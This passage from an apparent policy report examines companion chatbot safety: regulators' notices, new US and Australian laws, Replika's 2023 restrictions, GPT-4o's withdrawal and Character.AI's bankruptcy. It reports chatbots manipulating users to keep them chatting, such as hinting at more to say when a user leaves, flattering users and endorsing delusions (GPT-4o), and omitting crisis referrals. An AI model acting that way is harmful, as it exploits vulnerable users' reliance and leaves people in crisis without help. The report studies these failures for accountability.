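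Whether a company has any dedicated staff is more informative than whether it has 37 or 50. eSafety argues that automated tools need constant testing, and that people have to verify their decisions and hear appeals. If nobody has that job, a filter can stop working without anyone noticing. This was a real possibility at Nomi, which no longer recorded its tools' error rates.

### What changed after the notices

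The companies told eSafety about improvements that they had made or intended to make:

- Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for those under 18.
- Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, began redirecting messages linked to certain harms as they arrived, and upgraded its reporting system.
- Nomi added a hidden standing instruction that tells every companion to reject child sexual abuse and encouragement of self-harm. It also promised more age assurance.
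- Chub AI withdrew from Australia by blocking users there.

It is hard to credit the notices with all of this, because Chub AI blocked access from Australia on October 1, 2025, fifteen days before eSafety sent its notice. eSafety does link the withdrawal to its contacts with the company about child safety. Before leaving, Chub AI had told Australians who searched for some of its companions that the law restricted the content and that they should "use a VPN", a tool that hides a user's location. The withdrawal may protect Australian children who don't use a VPN, but it doesn't protect users in other countries.

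Less than two weeks after the notice, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat to under-18s. By then it also faced lawsuits from families and an inquiry in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the company presented the decision as a precedent that went further than its peers. Chai's restriction took effect on March 8, 2026, one day before the last of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material came into force. Those codes, which are binding and carry a large penalty, seem a likelier cause of Chai's restriction than the request for information five months earlier.

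Nomi's new instruction was easy to add, since it takes a few lines of text and no extra staff. It may help, but a model can fail to follow its instructions, especially in a long conversation, and Nomi still needed filters to catch replies that broke them. eSafety's summary mentions improvements to Nomi's detection of self-harm material but doesn't describe them.

### The American orders of September 2025

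In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked about money, the one subject that eSafety left out. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders reached six corporate groups. Of the seven, only Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, also received a notice from eSafety.

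The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required each company to file a special report within 45 days. The FTC's first question was how companies monetize user engagement. The agency also asked how they process what users write and generate replies, develop and approve characters, enforce age limits, and measure, test and monitor harm. The law lets the FTC use such orders for broad studies without accusing anyone of an offense.

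A company's full answer on engagement could settle questions that outside researchers can only study indirectly. For example, if a company had tested a stronger crisis referral on half its users and found that they spent 2% less time in the app, its next decision would show whether it was willing to accept that loss to keep the safeguard. Almost no evidence of this kind has been published.

The FTC has published no findings from the study, although the answers were due before the end of 2025. An earlier FTC study of large cloud companies' investments in AI developers led to a public staff report, announced in January 2025 (FTC, 2025), so the companion study may also produce one. In September 2026, the FTC was separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over serious risks from AI, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

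### What companies publish voluntarily

Voluntary reports can reveal more than any regulator has yet obtained. OpenAI published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and eSafety's findings contain nothing equivalent. No law required OpenAI to publish the estimate, and doing so exposed the company to headlines about a million people in crisis.

The companies' voluntary reports are not comparable, because each company chose to report something different. OpenAI estimated how common crises are, Anthropic tested how well Claude responds to them, Slingshot AI looked for cases that its classifier had missed, and Meta described how staff review alerts. Companies can also stop reporting a measure when its results become unfavorable. The developers of general-purpose chatbots have published much more than the companion companies. The number of people at Chai who work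 on safety became public only through a legal notice.

Outsiders can sometimes check claims that companies make voluntarily. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can alert a parent when a teenager may be at risk. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, linked accounts for four invented 13-year-olds to parent accounts in different countries and used the teenagers' accounts to ask about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian ones received none for at least five days after the tests, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

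Four accounts are far too few to estimate how often alerts fail, and new accounts may not be typical. Brinsa adds that testers at Common Sense Media received alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. But the test shows that the feature can fail to send an alert when most parents would expect one. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and complained that researchers do not apply the method consistently across AI products.

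### Whether safeguards keep pace

eSafety's findings describe one quarter of one year, which gives a level and not a trend. Character.AI's 540,000 users per member of safety staff could have been an improvement on the year before or a decline.

The snapshot is enough to give an answer where a company had no safeguard at all. Chub AI had nothing to detect self-harm in 2025, so its missed cases would rise in direct proportion to the number of users at risk. Nomi had filters on some of its models but no crisis referral, so more users in danger meant more people whom it did not refer to help. For Character.AI and Chai, the answer depends on figures that neither company has published.

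A regulator that wanted to see a trend would need the same few numbers every six months or so:

- weekly users, with one definition of an active user
- missed crises per million users, from clinicians who read a random sample of conversations
- the share of all messages and replies that pass through a filter
- safety staff in full-time equivalents, and how long a flagged conversation waits for one of them
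- scores on the same simulated-user test for each major version of the chatbot

The number of missed crises matters most, and it can fall even when each safety worker has more users to cover. If an app shrank from 20 million users to 12 million and cut its safety staff from 37 to 20, the number of users per safety worker would rise from 540,000 to 600,000. But if 0.15% of users were at risk throughout and a better filter raised detection from 90% to 95%, missed cases would fall from 3,000 to 900. A regulator that collected only staff numbers would miss this improvement and report a decline. Missed cases per million users would also fall, from 150 to 75, which separates the effect of the better filter from the effect of having fewer users.

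Australia's eSafety already has the legal power to require repeated reports, but it asked the companion companies for only a single report. The largest platforms have to report periodically on child sexual abuse material. In eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), a set of briefing papers released in July 2026, officials wrote that a third periodic report was on its way and that the first two showed companies taking some steps but not enough. They referred to the companion findings as completed work. eSafety has not published a second round of companion findings, and the report it had planned for May 2026 was its survey of children. Any second set of answers about Character.AI would have to come from the app's new owner.

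## What the law requires of companion chatbots

New York and California now require companion apps to direct suicidal users to help, and Australia has a similar duty. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to DeFiore's *New York's safeguards for AI companions are now in effect*. California's law followed on January 1, 2026, and Australia's codes on March 9. Neither state had this requirement from July to September 2025, the period eSafety's findings cover.

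### Duties already in force

A California law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), bars a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol to prevent content that could encourage suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial.

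If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and invitations. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

New York requires companion apps to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to provide a referral when they detect them, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Apps must also tell every user, adult or child, that the companion is a computer program that cannot feel human emotion. This notice must appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, according to plainstamp's compliance guide *New York AI Companion Models*. The average Character.AI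 user spends about two hours a day in the app, so sessions seldom last three hours and few people will see the repeated notice.

California and New York define companion chatbots differently. California's law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. New York's definition (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*) covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Because the definition requires all three features, a company could arguably avoid the New York law by removing the unprompted questions. But an app like Replika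 would lose a major part of its behavior, since its most common type of reply to simulated users was a curious one.

Neither California nor New York sets a minimum detection rate. The list of suicide-related terms that Character.AI used for adults in 2025 might count as a protocol in California, but a New York court could decide that it is not a reasonable effort.

Australia's codes began as a response to a different problem, children's access to pornography and other adult material. Industry bodies drafted them and eSafety registered them, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). A companion service must either stop its chatbot from generating such material or use age assurance to keep children from accessing it. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company faces the large penalty if it breaches a direction to comply, so one that falls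 short of the codes may get a chance to fix the problem first.

### New laws for children

California and New York each passed a second law in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on September 10, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's on October 28. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and that it was supported by OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing. The table compares the enacted text of SB 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), with the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

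| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who gets the protections | under-18s, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | everyone, until the company determines that a user is an adult |
| Memory of earlier chats | off, unless a parent turns it on | no use of health or personal details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours old |
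| Time limits | one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | none |
| Relationships | reasonable measures against romance, claims of emotion and claims of a special bond | no suggestion of a personal relationship or human emotions |
| Flattery | reasonable measures against excessive praise | none allowed |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
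| Lawsuits by families | yes, for actual harm | no new right to sue |

New York's law prohibits 12 features, including personal opinions, emotional appeals and unprompted questions about feelings. A companion app without any of them would have little left that makes it a companion. The law also covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A homework assistant that tells a 15-year-old "I think your essay is wonderful" could violate two of the prohibitions.

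In 2025, California considered a near-ban on companion chatbots for children. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have prohibited offering children a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would cut minors off from AI altogether. SB 1119 lets companies offer companions to children if the companies meet detailed conditions.

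One of those conditions applies when a company determines that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It should not alert the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm.

The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in the protections for minors under California's companion chatbot statutes. On January 1, 2027, SB 1119 removes the older law's special duties toward known minors, including break reminders and measures against sexual content. Their replacements do not begin until July 1. The general crisis protocol stays in force throughout, and companies can keep the reminders voluntarily.

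### How the duties change a company's choices

Every company must have a crisis protocol, whatever its size, so the cost per user is highest for small companies. But because competitors must have one too, adding it puts a company at less of a disadvantage than if it acted alone. SB 1119 also requires a written risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. That could be a serious burden for Nomi, which has a tiny staff, or Chai, which constantly adds new models, though the law reduces the burden by allowing one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots.

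Excluding children is a cheaper option for small companies. An operator that does so must determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but avoids nearly all of SB 1119's other requirements. This will often be the rational choice for a small companion app with few paying teenagers. Companion apps will therefore probably become adults-only, while large general-purpose services build separate versions for teenagers.

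Because penalties apply per child, a company's potential liability grows with its number of users. A company that negligently left memory switched on for 1,000 children could owe up to $5 million, about as much as Character.AI earned in August 2026. For 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. This partly corrects the problem that rare harms multiply as a company grows while its costs do not. However, prosecutors still have to discover the violation, and a company close to bankruptcy may not be able to pay.

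Limits on engagement features work more directly, because they remove options from the company's A/B tests. California will bar chatbots from discouraging a child from taking a break, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. These rules cover several of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found chatbots using when users said goodbye. It is less clear whether they cover the most effective tactic in that study, hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say, since a hint does not openly discourage anyone from leaving. New York prohibits outputs that prioritize engagement over safety guardrails, but proving a violation might require the company's training records.

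A duty to publish figures costs little and could be very useful if it covered the right ones. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state will post the data online. Companies do not have to report how many users were at risk or how many of them they missed. If every alarm triggered a referral, the hypothetical service with one million weekly users would issue 11,335 referrals a week. If its detection rate then fell by half, from 90% to 45%, the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 825, but referrals would fall by only 6%, to 10,660, because most alarms are false.

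SB 1119's independent audits could reveal more, since the auditor must describe how the company tested its safeguards and the company must publish a summary. The first audits are due by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's August revenue was equivalent to about $64 million a year. All companion apps together were earning about $600 million a year on mobile devices in early 2026, so probably no specialist companion company will need an audit before 2032 unless the market grows substantially. The exemption spares small firms a large bill, but until it ends the audits will cover companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots did much better in MIRROR-Eval than the exempt companion apps.

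### Italy's action against Replika

Regulators can act against companion chatbots under general laws. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika's Italian users under the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante objected that the app had no real age check, gave children unsuitable replies, and could increase the risks to emotionally fragile people by influencing their mood. Replika restricted erotic role-play the same month, which distressed many users.

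In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had not explained the processing properly. It also found that Luka had no way to verify users' ages when the order came, although the company claimed to exclude minors. Luka had since added age checks, but the Garante judged them still deficient.

The fine came to about €9 for each of Replika's roughly 542,000 monthly users worldwide, a substantial sum for a small company. The fine took 26 months, while the order took effect immediately. The Garante did not have to prove that a conversation had harmed anyone, which is the hardest part of a bereaved family's lawsuit. The weakness of this approach is that a companion chatbot with excellent privacy notices and age checks could still respond badly to an adult in crisis.

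### Rules elsewhere and in Congress

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would require services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when a user explicitly mentions suicide. Larger services, defined as those with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, would also need a security assessment. That threshold is low enough to include most of the well-known apps.

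The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI that causes significant harm through manipulation or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Since August 2026, it has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent.

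In June 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117. The package left out a general duty of care, which is a legal obligation to protect users from foreseeable harm. Senators consider this duty essential, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, some of which cover chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

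Two other bipartisan bills deal specifically with chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act, which senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set a national framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

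The federal government may also try to remove state rules. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funds from states with onerous ones, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety*. An order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a company deciding whether to build an expensive compliance system has to consider that a court might strike the law down.

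### Age checks and the objections to them

A company cannot identify children without checking adults too. Companion apps would therefore have to ask adults to prove their age to a service that may store conversations about their sexual fantasies or depression. A leak that connected those conversations to a user's passport could do lasting damage.

Both states try to limit the risk. New York requires companies to offer a choice of age-check methods, at least one of which must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. California relies first on a signal from the phone's operating system that gives only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Eichen and Leong report that, for websites, proposed regulations would allow facial age estimation, identity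 documents and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. These protections are good in principle, and an age bracket reveals far less than a passport, but users have to trust companies to delete what they collect.

The checks will also misclassify some users. Suppose a service has one million users, including 50,000 children, and its age estimate is wrong for 5% of each group. It would give 2,500 children the adult version and put 47,500 adults in the children's version until they proved their age another way. California's phone signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the account, so a child using a parent's phone would look like an adult.

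In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective and prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. Parental controls are also limited, because many parents do not know that their child uses a companion chatbot. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. This concern is fair for small companies, which must pay lawyers to compare a three-hour notice in one state with a one-hour limit in another. However, Eichen and Leong note that draft rules in Colorado would accept largely the same age checks as California.

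New York's ban on personal opinions and flattery seems more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than limits on session length or push notifications, because it restricts what a chatbot says rather than how the product is designed. The state can reply that the ban restricts what a company's chatbot tells children and leaves adults free once they pass an age check. But adults would still have to pass that check before having lawful conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has raised related objections to the federal bills. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues that one of these bills would take decisions about AI away from individual families. SB 1119 partly avoids this problem by letting parents change the defaults, though a teenager without a linked parent account cannot change them.

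Some users will move to apps that ignore the law. Chub AI has advised Australians to use a VPN, an easy way for a determined user to get around a national rule. eSafety has said it could respond by using its powers against the app stores and search engines that help people find such apps, according to *Australia turns its AI crackdown on the gatekeepers* (2026). That would make unregulated companions harder to find, which probably matters most for children who are only curious. It would do little to stop someone from running an openly available model on their own computer.

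### Early evidence on compliance

No published study has measured whether any of these laws reduced harm. The new children's laws have not taken effect, and the first SB 243 reports, covering 2026, are not due until July 2027.

MIRROR-Eval tested Replika and Character.AI when both American crisis laws were in force, and most of the conversations about a suicide plan contained no referral. This is early evidence about compliance with the crisis duties, but it does not prove a violation, because the team was partly based in Singapore and the apps may behave differently for users in California or New York. An attorney general could easily settle the matter by running the same test from an address in the state.

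The worst results in that test were for a 68-year-old widow. The American laws entitle adults like her to a crisis referral and a notice that the chatbot is not human. The new limits on memory, flattery and session length don't cover these adults unless a company chooses to apply them to everyone.

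## What happened to users and revenue when companies added restrictions

In February 2023, Luka stopped Replika's companions from engaging in erotic role-play. The restriction applied to adults as well as children, in every country. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, but that order can't fully explain a worldwide change.

### Replika in 2023

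After Replika added restrictions, companions that had flirted with users the day before began changing the subject. Many of these users had paid about $70 a year for a subscription that let them make the companion a romantic partner, and Replika's advertisements had promoted sexual content. That March, Reuters reported that the app had about 250,000 paying subscribers.

On Replika's Reddit forum, users described their partners as lobotomized, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the abrupt change had hurt people. She let everyone who had joined before February 1 switch back to the January version, but did not at first give that choice to people who joined later.

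De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, using posts on the forum and experiments. The more strongly users felt that the companion had become a different individual, the more they mourned and the less they valued the updated companion. In one experiment, users of AI companions felt closer to the companion than to their best human friend.

A safeguard can therefore hurt the people who most need protection if it suddenly changes a character they depend on. It is unclear how many people this safeguard hurt, because the forum attracted the most committed users, and the angriest of them had the most reason to post.

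Luka did not publish how many subscribers canceled. If one in ten had left, the company would have lost about $1.75 million a year, which would hurt a small firm but probably not bankrupt it. Luka restored the feature for people who already had a relationship with a companion but kept the limit for newcomers, who had no such relationship to lose. That suggests restricting new accounts harms a company much less than restricting existing ones.

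### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a general-purpose chatbot. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-4o was the model that had received the sycophantic update that April. People who used it for company found GPT-5 less warm, and they protested so strongly that Sam Altman promised within about a day to return GPT-4o to paying subscribers.

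Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest, known as #Keep4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had a relationship with it. Lai concluded that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a campaign, which fits the Replika episode.

The second withdrawal of GPT-4o went more smoothly. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that means 0.1% of roughly 800 million weekly users, it is 800,000 people, more than Replika's monthly users. Only paying users could still select the model, so its share among them was higher. If 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, about 2% of them were choosing GPT-4o.

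ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out to 800 million two months later. But the weekly count would not fall if people kept opening the app but talked to it less, and OpenAI's managers seem to have worried about that. *The New York Times* reported, in the article that *The Star* reprinted, that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

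This is rare evidence of a company treating a safer product as a problem for engagement. It doesn't show how much the safety changes affected engagement, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and Turley also cited unusually strong competition. The same month, Altman wrote that restrictions adopted to protect users' mental health had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for people without mental health problems, and he promised a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI released a warmer model in November.

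OpenAI could make its chatbot warmer without bringing back the earlier risks, since its later models were far less likely than GPT-4o to endorse delusions in DelusionEval. ChatGPT kept growing in the meantime, but disappointing users who wanted a companion was less risky for OpenAI, whose chatbot had hundreds of other uses, than for Character.AI, which had no other business.

### Character.AI before and after its restrictions

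Character.AI added safeguards over about 18 months, during which nearly everything else about the company also changed.

| Period | Safety measures | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | | The founders and dozens of employees leave for Google, which pays $2.7 billion for a license |
| October to December 2024 | Crisis pop-ups, a separate model for under-18s, a notice after an hour of use | Megan Garcia sues |
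| March 2025 | Weekly activity emails for parents | |
| Mid-2025 | | Advertisements begin |
| September 2025 | | Disney demands the removal of its characters |
| October to November 2025 | A two-hour daily limit for under-18s, then no open-ended chat from November 25 | |
| Early 2026 | Age assurance in Australia | In-app purchases begin, and the company settles five lawsuits |

Sacra describes the two-hour limit as a way to taper teenagers' access before the full ban. Teenagers kept some features, including Stories, a form of interactive fiction.

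The next table compares figures from 2025 with the latest ones. The 2025 figures come from PYMNTS and Liu, and the latest come from chief executive Colin Adams's court declaration, as reported by Bot Mutiny and Rijo. The last three rows are calculations.

| | 2025 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (February) | 12 million |
| Average time per day | 75 minutes | about 120 minutes |
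| Monthly revenue | about $2.5 million (mid-year) | $5.3 million |
| Monthly computing costs | $10 million | about $7 million (January to August average) |
| Revenue per monthly user | 12.5 cents | 44 cents |
| Computing cost per monthly user | 50 cents | 58 cents |
| Computing costs minus revenue | $7.5 million a month | $1.7 million a month |

The app lost 40% of its users, but its revenue doubled despite the ban. It also came much closer to covering its computing costs than before the ban, because it had added advertisements and paid extras and found cheaper ways to run its models. It might have earned still more with teenagers on the app.

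The ban also seems too small to account for all the lost users. According to Kentucky's complaint, which drew on the company's records, the app had 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and 2.1 million of them, about 10%, had a declared age under 18. If the same share applied to monthly users and every declared minor left, the ban would explain 2 million of the departures but not the other 6 million.

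However, declared ages understate the number of minors. The states told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had probably misclassified many minors as adults, according to Bot Mutiny. The ban could explain the whole decline only if 40% of users were minors whom the company identified and removed. That is hard to believe, because the company relied on self-declared ages for most of this time. Some adults may also have left because they did not want to prove their age.

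When he announced the ban, Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, told *TechCrunch* that the company had already lost a good part of its teenage audience because of earlier measures for under-18s, and that he expected more teenagers to leave. This is the clearest admission by a companion company that safeguards reduce use, though he gave no figures.

The decline may have had other causes. Growth had stalled before most of the safeguards existed. In November 2024, Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese AI company Moonshot, observed that Character.AI had attracted many users early but then struggled to reach a wider public (Liu). Disney also sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter, first reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and Character.AI then removed characters that Disney had flagged. This gave fans of those characters a reason to leave that was unrelated to safety.

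The company also replaced its own models with cheaper ones built on openly available systems. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, calls the changes to the product "enshittification", a slang term for making a service worse to save or make money. Users who complained about duller characters could not easily tell whether a stricter filter or a cheaper model was to blame. Total user and revenue figures don't separate the two causes either.

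Total chat time may hardly have fallen. If the same share of monthly users opened the app on a typical day in both periods, and the two averages are comparable, 12 million users averaging 120 minutes would have chatted only 4% less in total than 20 million averaging 75 minutes. The people who left would mostly have been light users. Character.AI would then have been serving a smaller group of much heavier users, which is worrying for a company trying to reduce emotional reliance.

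### Why Character.AI failed

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without saying which mattered most.

Adams wrote in his declaration that the technology was expensive to operate and that the company had "at all times" struggled with profitability. According to Bot Mutiny, computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, before the main restrictions, and subscription revenue sometimes fell below $1 million a month.

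Legal costs contributed to the failure, but Koebler reports that, according to the filings, the business was unsustainable even without them. According to published figures, the company spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits from January to August 2026, bringing its combined spending on pay and computing to about $9.5 million a month. Monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Even without spending on lawyers, settlements, age checks, marketing or app store fees, the company would have lost more than $4 million a month.

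Legal costs are not public, but their upper limit can be estimated. Rijo puts computing at 45% of costs. If that share applies to the same eight months, total costs were about $125 million. Subtracting computing and pay leaves $49 million, or roughly $6 million a month, for everything else. Legal costs could have been a large part of that, and removing them would have reduced the losses but not ended them.

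Lost users are an even weaker explanation. In 2026, the average user cost more in computing than they brought in, so losing one made the company slightly better off. The users who left were probably not average, since light users cost less to serve. But even if the company had kept all 2 million declared minors, earned 44 cents a month from each and paid nothing to serve them, it would have gained about $880,000 a month, roughly a tenth of its monthly loss.

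Low revenue per user was a much bigger problem. To break even through subscriptions alone, Character.AI would have needed about 850,000 more subscribers at $9.99 a month, in addition to its roughly 280,000. Subscribers would then have made up more than 9% of its users, up from just over 2%. Apple's and Google's commissions would have raised the number needed further.

Many AI companies lose money on their users and survive because investors keep funding them. Bot Mutiny summarizes Koebler's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can subsidize AI with advertising. Character.AI could do neither, and its legal troubles were probably a major reason. Its investment bank approached 28 potential buyers and received one unusable offer. The banker blamed the company's lawsuits and pressure from regulators (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable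 offer from 28 potential buyers*).

Character.AI still had $59.4 million in cash when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). That was enough for about seven months at the rate it was losing money in August. But it also owed more than $50 million, as Law360 reports in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its board seems to have chosen to sell while the business still had value.

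The most likely explanation is that Character.AI lost money on its ordinary business and its legal problems deterred anyone who might have covered the losses. Those problems arose from claims that the app had harmed children and checked ages poorly, so the company suffered partly because it added safeguards too late. Without the lawsuits, it would still have needed a buyer, but it might have found one.

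### The sale, the users and the pending claims

Disney, which had threatened Character.AI in September 2025, agreed a year later to pay $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of its technology and other intellectual property. Rijo reports that 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees moved to Disney before the Chapter 11 filing and that 18 remained. Under a transition agreement dated September 18, which *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions among the sale terms, Disney provides services that keep the app running.

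These departures matter for safety. Of the 37 trust and safety staff that Character.AI reported to eSafety, 26 were on its own payroll. It can now have at most 18, and only if every remaining employee works solely on trust and safety. Outside moderators, vendors and Disney's temporary help may fill part of the gap. The company asked the court for permission to keep paying essential suppliers, including safety vendors, up to $2.5 million (Rijo, 2026: *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*).

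Disney did not want to run the app, so Character.AI needed another buyer for the rest. On November 14, it chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the firm's backers secret. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

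At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International. The two winning bids total about 5% of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023. A bankruptcy sale usually frees the buyer from old claims, so the tripling of the price fits the banker's view that those claims had scared buyers away.

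The court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.

Little changes immediately for most users. Their accounts, characters and chat histories move with the app, and they can still delete an account or export its data. The company has argued that its 163 million current and past users are not creditors, so it tells them about the case by blog post and in-app notice instead of by mail.

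It is less certain what happens to users' conversations afterwards. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) examined the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction. The contract requires a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again. Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks expire when the sale closes, and the buyer accepts no privacy or safety duties after that date.

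Forty-two attorneys general objected, Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

The company then announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that no under-18s' accounts would go to the buyer, and that Smirks and Pangs was committed to high standards of safety and privacy. Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but it depends on knowing who is a minor. A 14-year-old who signed up as an adult would have their chats transferred with everyone else's.

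A buyer could also end the ban on open-ended chat for minors, which the states noted was voluntary and could be reversed at any time. They asked for conditions on any sale, including age checks that do not rely only on declared birth dates, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters who pose as doctors or therapists. They had tried to negotiate such terms with Character.AI before the bankruptcy but could not reach an agreement. A new owner that readmitted teenagers would soon face new laws in New York and California, so it would have little commercial reason to do so in those states.

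People with claims against the company are in a worse position than its users. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits. States can usually continue enforcement actions, such as Kentucky's, but cannot simply collect a penalty. The Smirks and Pangs contract requires an order freeing Smirks and Pangs from liability for anything that happened in chats before the sale. A family with a valid claim would therefore have to share whatever the old company has left with its other creditors. The bankruptcy does not eliminate claims against other defendants.

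*Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney also sought protection, with proposed terms that included a release of claims reaching back to the beginning of time. Companies in any industry can end up unable to compensate the people they harm. With companion apps, the assets for sale also include conversations that families might need as evidence.

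### Chai's charges and the smaller developers

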